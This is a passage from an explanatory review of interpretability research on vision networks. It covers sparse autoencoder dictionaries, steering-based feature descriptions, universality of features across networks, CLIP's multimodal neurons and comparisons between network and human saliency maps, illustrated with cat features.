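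The edits test whether a feature depends on the object, but not whether a classifier uses the feature. The scores also average over all kinds of object, so they don't show how well the cat features did.

### Are features really directions?

Sparse autoencoders are based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network's activations are sums of many nearly perpendicular directions, each matching something a person can understand. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate this hypothesis into parts. A sparse autoencoder can learn more features than there are neurons, with nearly perpendicular directions and few features active at once, and a person may still be unable to name any of them. Most evaluations measure the first three properties and assume that people can understand the features.

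To measure it, Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a score from research on language models:

1. Divide each photograph into a 4 by 4 grid and have a captioning model describe every tile.
2. Show a language model the captions and the feature's activations for five photographs that strongly activate it, and ask what they have in common.
3. Give a language model this explanation and the captions for ten other photographs, five strongly activating and five random, and ask it to predict the activation of each tile.
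4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

A feature for pointed ears should score highly if the captions mention ears, because the language model can then predict which tiles activate it. In one test, shuffling the captions at random lowered the average score from 0.35 to −0.01. In a study with 16 people and two features, one for branches and one for water, the people's scores and the language model's scores had a correlation of 0.62. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.13 to 0.87, because the study covered only 14 usable images.

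The researchers then compared 27 autoencoders, one for each combination of three autoencoder types, three vision transformers and three photograph collections. All of them reconstructed the activations well, accounting for at least 89% of the variance, but their average explanation scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. These scores did not correlate with the Monosemanticity Score, and neither measure correlated strongly with reconstruction quality or dictionary structure. Autoencoders with fewer active features tended to have directions that overlapped more, the opposite of what the hypothesis suggests.

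These results are stronger evidence against the measures than against the hypothesis. As Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge, a low explanation score may come from a poor caption, since a captioning model can leave out the whiskers in a tile that shows half a cat. One of the three types of autoencoder was also a weak test of sparse features, because about half of its features were active at a time. For each vision transformer, the greatest overlap between directions in this type was the same to four decimal places for all three collections of photographs, which suggests that training may have changed those directions very little.

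Other researchers question the hypothesis more directly. Some features may form a curve or a surface in the space of activations instead of a single direction. The angle of a cat's head is a plausible example, because the activations could change gradually as the head turns. A sparse autoencoder would then split the angles among several features, much as separate curve detectors in InceptionV1 respond to different orientations.

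### Different dictionaries from the same network

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, so two runs on the same activations can give different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2026) report this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, which Stępień and colleagues and Chiaburu and colleagues both cite. Leask and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that the method doesn't find one correct set of basic features.

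Klotz and colleagues list three ways in which a dictionary can divide concepts into features awkwardly. For cats, one run might learn a single feature for whiskers while another learns separate features for left and right whiskers. A feature for pointed ears might fail to respond to Siamese cats because a separate Siamese feature already accounts for their ears. Or whiskers and noses might share a single feature, as in the arithmetic above. All of these dictionaries could rebuild the activations about equally well.

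Autoencoders with the same average scores can still learn different features. Stępień and colleagues trained each type of autoencoder five times, and most of the average scores hardly varied. The ordinary autoencoder, for example, assigned photographs to the right ImageNet class 76.0% of the time, with almost no variation between runs. Someone who finds a whisker feature in one autoencoder therefore has to train others and look for it again before concluding that the network itself represents whiskers as one direction.

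### Describing a feature by switching it on

People can't inspect thousands of features one by one, so researchers usually automate the work by showing a language model the images that activate each feature most and asking what they have in common. Like a person, the model may label a sofa feature "cat" if its top images all contain cats.

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, used no photographs of the feature at all. They worked with Gemma 3 and InternVL3, two vision-language models in which a vision transformer passes its output to a language model. They gave the transformer a blank white image and added one feature's direction to the activations at every position:

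new activations = activations for the blank image + α · (feature's direction)

Here α sets the strength. The researchers then asked the language model to describe the image. Since the image is blank, any content in the description should come from the feature, the question or the language model's general tendencies. To rule out the last two, they also tried random directions of the same length and directions belonging to other features. These descriptions matched the original features much less closely.

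Captioning the images that activate a feature most strongly shows when the feature is active, while steering shows how the later layers and the language model use it. In one example, the top images led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", but steering produced a description of a dense cluster of branches with berries that didn't mention a bird.

Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in how well the described region overlapped with the active one. For Gemma 3, steering had described 125 features as background that the language model described as animals when it saw top images with the active areas highlighted. When the rest of each image was hidden, this happened for only 23 features. These features were chosen for their disagreement, so the counts don't show how common the mistake is, but they do show how a feature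 for the room could be labelled as a cat.

But steering alone did worse on most tests. In one of them, an image generator drew pictures from each description, and the score was how often such a picture activated the feature more than a random photograph did. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Basis of the description | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering over a blank image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top five images, active areas highlighted | 0.791 | 0.775 |
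| The same images, with steering | 0.838 | 0.833 |

The best descriptions came from steering the feature while showing the model the feature's top images. Descriptions from top images tended to be more accurate when they agreed with those from steering, so each method can be used to check the other. Steering worked better as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

Steering is an intervention, but it changes the model's verbal description of an image. A feature that makes Gemma 3 describe pointed ears when shown a blank image would not necessarily raise any classifier's cat logit. Adding one feature at every position of a white image also produces activations that no photograph would cause, a problem shared with feature visualisation.

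### Turning a changed feature back into a picture

Some differences between features are hard to put into words. Two features might respond to the same patch of a tabby's coat, one to the darkness of the stripes and the other to their spacing. Their top images and heat maps would look almost identical. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) address this in *From Activation to Intervention* by changing a feature's strength and using a decoder network to turn the changed activations back into a picture.

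For each patch where the feature is mainly active, they compute

h′ = h + (γ − 1) · z · w

where h is the patch's activations, z the feature's strength, w its direction and γ a multiplier. With γ = 1 nothing changes, with γ = 0 the feature disappears, and with γ = 2 it doubles. Because the formula adds only the change to the original activations, the autoencoder's reconstruction errors don't enter the picture. If reducing one feature made the stripes fade and reducing the other moved them apart, the two features would no longer look alike.

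Gu and colleagues tested whether these pictures help by asking GPT-5.6-Terra, a model from OpenAI, which of two similar photographs activated a feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the model's accuracy for features from DINOv3 on photographs of North American birds and on ImageNet.

| Evidence about the feature | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Description in words | 62.8% | 74.1% |
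| Top images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Top images and altered pictures | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Top images and images with low activation | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of picture | 74.8% | 76.2% |

The altered pictures helped with birds, whose species often differ in small details of plumage, but not with the broader classes of ImageNet. They did raise ImageNet accuracy by about half a percentage point with features from SigLIP 2. Adding photographs that barely activate the feature helped more in every case. Cat breeds, like bird species, differ in coat and markings, so the method might be useful for them, but Gu and colleagues tested only birds, cars and ImageNet as a whole.

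The decoder also limits what we can infer from the pictures about a feature. It has learned what natural images look like, so it may fill in details that usually accompany a change. If strengthening a feature gives a cat longer whiskers and a broader muzzle, the feature may represent only one of them.

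## Do different networks learn the same cat features?

Most of the neurons described so far, including the probable whisker detector and the dog-head circuit, belong to InceptionV1, a single classifier from 2014. If other networks learn much the same features, these findings apply to image classifiers in general; otherwise, they may be little help in explaining how a newer one recognises a cat.

### The universality claim

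Olah and colleagues proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", a claim they call universality. This is uncontroversial for the first layer, where networks trained on photographs reliably learn edge-like filters. In later layers of AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, they found curve detectors and neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other. None of their examples of shared features was an ear or a head. They called their evidence anecdotal and left open whether such simple features are the exception or the rule.

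Their warning about confusing a fur detector with a dog-body detector matters even more when the two neurons belong to different networks and correlation is the only evidence that they match. Suppose that out of 100 photographs, 40 show dogs, 10 show cats and the rest show nothing furry. A fur detector in one network is active for all 50 animpictures, and a dog-body detector in another is active for only the 40 dogs. Their correlation is about 0.82, even though only the fur detector responds to cats.

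A stronger test would be to work out what several features detect, find the same features in many networks, and check whether similar weights connect them. No one appears to have run this test for a cat's head.

### Matching neurons by their activations

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, compared networks that should have been easy to match. They trained four networks on ImageNet with almost the same design as AlexNet, differing only in their random starting weights. All four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy. For neuron i in one network and neuron j in another, the researchers computed the correlation

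r(i, j) = average of (aᵢ − μᵢ) · (bⱼ − μⱼ) / (σᵢ · σⱼ)

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the two activations at the same place in the same photograph, μ is a neuron's average activation and σ its standard deviation. They then looked for each neuron's best partner in the same layer of the other network.

| Convolutional layer | Neurons with no partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| First | 17% |
| Second | 37% |
| Third | 63% |
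| Fourth | 92% |
| Fifth | 75% |

Only about 30 of the 384 neurons in the fourth layer had a partner, even by this lenient standard. The later layers are also where one would expect detectors for parts of animals.

Two networks can still share a feature without having matching neurons. For example, one might use a single neuron to detect whiskers while the other uses three together. Li and colleagues therefore tried to predict each neuron's activation from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that favoured using few of them. An average of 4.7 neurons was enough for a good prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. Predictions in the other three layers were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers didn't fully understand why. The features in those layers may differ between the networks, or the fitting may have failed.

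*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) searched for matches between much less similar networks. Its eight models included a ResNet-50 trained on class labels, networks trained without labels, a version of CLIP, and three image generators. The method works as follows:

1. Have a generator draw 1,600 pictures, and record the activation map of each of its neurons.
2. Run the pictures through a recognition network and record its maps too.
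3. Enlarge the maps to the same size and correlate every neuron in one network with every neuron in the other, whatever their layers.
4. Keep a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five best matches.
5. Repeat with other recognition networks, and keep the generator's neurons that have a partner in all of them.
6. Group neurons that respond to the same thing.

This typically left around 50 shared concepts, a small number for networks with thousands of neurons each. For a generator trained on cat photographs, they included the nose, the ears and the cat's outline.

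The researchers also used the matched neurons to turn a picture of a dog into one of a cat. They ran a photograph of a dog through a recognition network, then adjusted the cat generator's input until its matched neurons had similar activation maps. The generator produced a cat in the dog's pose. This is good evidence that the matched neurons track corresponding parts of the two animals. For the same reason, those neurons probably don't help much in telling a cat from a dog. A nose detector that works equally well on both would help a classifier find the face, but the classifier would need other features to choose the label.

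Matching neurons in two networks may both detect something other than what their names suggest. One shared concept seemed to be a dog's tongue, but in a picture of a dog with no visible tongue, both networks activated where the tongue would normally be. They had apparently learned the same correlation between tongues and their surroundings.

The method also failed on diffusion models in 2023. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) shows matched neurons between diffusion models and OpenCLIP at four sizes, so the earlier failure doesn't mean that diffusion models share no neurons with other networks.

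### One dictionary for several networks

Matching single neurons misses features that are spread over many. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, instead trained one sparse autoencoder on three vision transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP and a network trained on ImageNet labels. Each network has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share a dictionary of 6,144 concepts. At every training step, the program picks one network at random, encodes its activations, and tries to rebuild the activations of all three from that code:

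loss = Σⱼ ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − D⁽ʲ⁾ · z⁽ⁱ⁾‖

Here z⁽ⁱ⁾ is the code from the chosen network i, D⁽ʲ⁾ is the decoder for network j, and A⁽ʲ⁾ is network j's activations. If concept 12 stood for ears in one network and cushions in another, the rebuilt activations would be wrong, so training favours giving each concept number the same meaning in every network.

More than 1,000 concepts were active about equally often in all three networks. That alone doesn't make them the same feature, because an ear concept could be active on 100 patches in each network without any patch being the same. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also measured how often a concept active in one network was active on the same patch in the other two. For roughly the 100 most important concepts, this happened 50% to 80% of the time. Over a longer list of 1,000, it happened 34% of the time for SigLIP, 33% for the network trained on labels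 and 27% for DINOv2.

Animal parts were among the shared concepts. The published examples include a dog's face without the eyes, an animal's haunch, open jaws, and the faces of animals in a group. The researchers picked these examples by hand, and none was specific to cats.

They also report that the most widely shared concepts tend to be the most important, with a correlation of 0.63, or 0.89 among concepts that were often active in all three networks at once. "Important" means contributing a lot to the rebuilt activations, not to a class score. Some of the correlation probably comes from how sharing and importance are measured, because a concept that is active on many patches has more chances to coincide across networks and also contributes more to the average activation.

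Other concepts belonged mainly to one network. DINOv2 had concepts for converging perspective lines and tilted scenes, and SigLIP had some that responded to both an object and writing about it. When the researchers trained a separate autoencoder on each network, only 23% to 38% of the shared concepts had a close match in that network's autoencoder. Joint training may have found features that the separate autoencoders missed, or it may have made the networks' features seem more similar than they are. We can't tell which from this comparison, because even two autoencoders trained on the same network can learn different features.

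None of these matches shows that a classifier uses the shared features. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* comes closer. It learns sparse features across the layers of two networks at once and traces those that lead to a class, with a rabbit as its opening example. A few hundred shared features per pair of networks kept 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both networks. This is evidence that shared features can do most of the classifying, though the comparison is with the circuits, not the original networks.

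### Photographs, drawings and words

Training on captions can produce features that training on labels alone does little to encourage. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found neurons in CLIP that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and images of its written name. In its summary of the work, OpenAI describes a "Spider-Man" neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character. OpenAI also mentions neurons for animals but gives no example for cats.

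Some neurons in CLIP respond to both objects and written text, so writing in an image can change how CLIP classifies it. One neuron responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$". Adding those characters to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank, and handwritten text in real photographs could also cause errors. By analogy, a label reading "cat" might count as evidence of a cat in CLIP, while a classifier that hadn't learned to recognise words would have to rely on the animal's appearance. Two networks can therefore agree on ordinary photographs of cats and still have different cat features.

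Some language models have similar features even for drawings made entirely of text. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied ASCII art, which arranges typed characters into a picture, and SVG code, which describes a picture as instructions, such as a circle of a given size at a given position. Willison (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, quotes their finding that a feature active over the eyes of an ASCII face is also active for eyes in SVG code and in prose in several languages. They also found features for mouths, ears, and whole drawings of dogs and cats.

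These are the most explicit cat features in any of the work on shared features, but they come from a model that processes text, not from an image classifier. Anthropic, the AI company that published the update, also asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

The same feature can be computed in different ways. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) compared how vision-language models handle matching tasks with pictures and with text, and found that they used different components for each. Swapping the components that process the question or produce the answer preserved performance, but swapping those that process the picture or text itself reduced it. A model might therefore use largely separate components to recognise "cat" in a photograph and in a sentence.

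### Do networks and people use the same parts of a picture?

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 networks with maps of the regions that people consider important. The maps came mainly from ClickMe, a game in which a player reveals parts of an ImageNet picture until a network can name the object. The game covered 196,499 pictures. In pictures of animals, people mostly chose parts of the face.

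For each network, the researchers made a saliency map from the gradient of its output and computed the map's rank correlation with the human map of the same picture. They divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the participants. A score of 100% therefore means that a network's maps match the human maps as closely as the maps from the two halves match each other.

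The best ordinary network, DenseNet121, scored 38%, which corresponds to a raw correlation of only about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement with the human maps fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, scored 22% for agreement, about the same as the much less accurate BagNet-33. Half of the 84 networks scored no higher than a single average of the human maps, which mostly marks the centre of the picture regardless of what the picture shows.

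Saliency maps are an indirect measure, and players may not use the regions they believe are important. Fel and colleagues therefore ran another test, in which 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a picture showed an animal. The pictures revealed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that other people had marked as important. The researchers gave the networks the same pictures and compared how quickly people's and networks' accuracy rose as more pixels became visible. Again, more accurate networks tended to resemble people less. The researchers didn't report results for cats separately in either test, and a person and a network that agree on a region may still use different features within it.

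Later networks have continued the trend. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found the closest agreement in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which captured about half of the variation in the human maps. This fits the earlier evidence that adversarial training pushes a network away from patterns people can't see. Agreement dropped steeply among more accurate networks. Linsley and colleagues suggest that these networks use other cues, such as background textures and watermarks.

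This doesn't contradict the near-human scores of some recent networks on the visual anagrams, which a network can solve only by using the arrangement of the parts. The maps estimate what a network responds to in an ordinary photograph, where a cat's face, its fur and the sofa may all be evidence for the same label.

Training can reduce this divergence without lowering accuracy. Fel and colleagues retrained four networks with an extra term in the loss that penalised differences between the network's saliency map and the human one. A vision transformer's agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ImageNet improved by about 4%. The same architecture can therefore learn to rely more on the regions people choose, but training on labels alone does little to bring this about.
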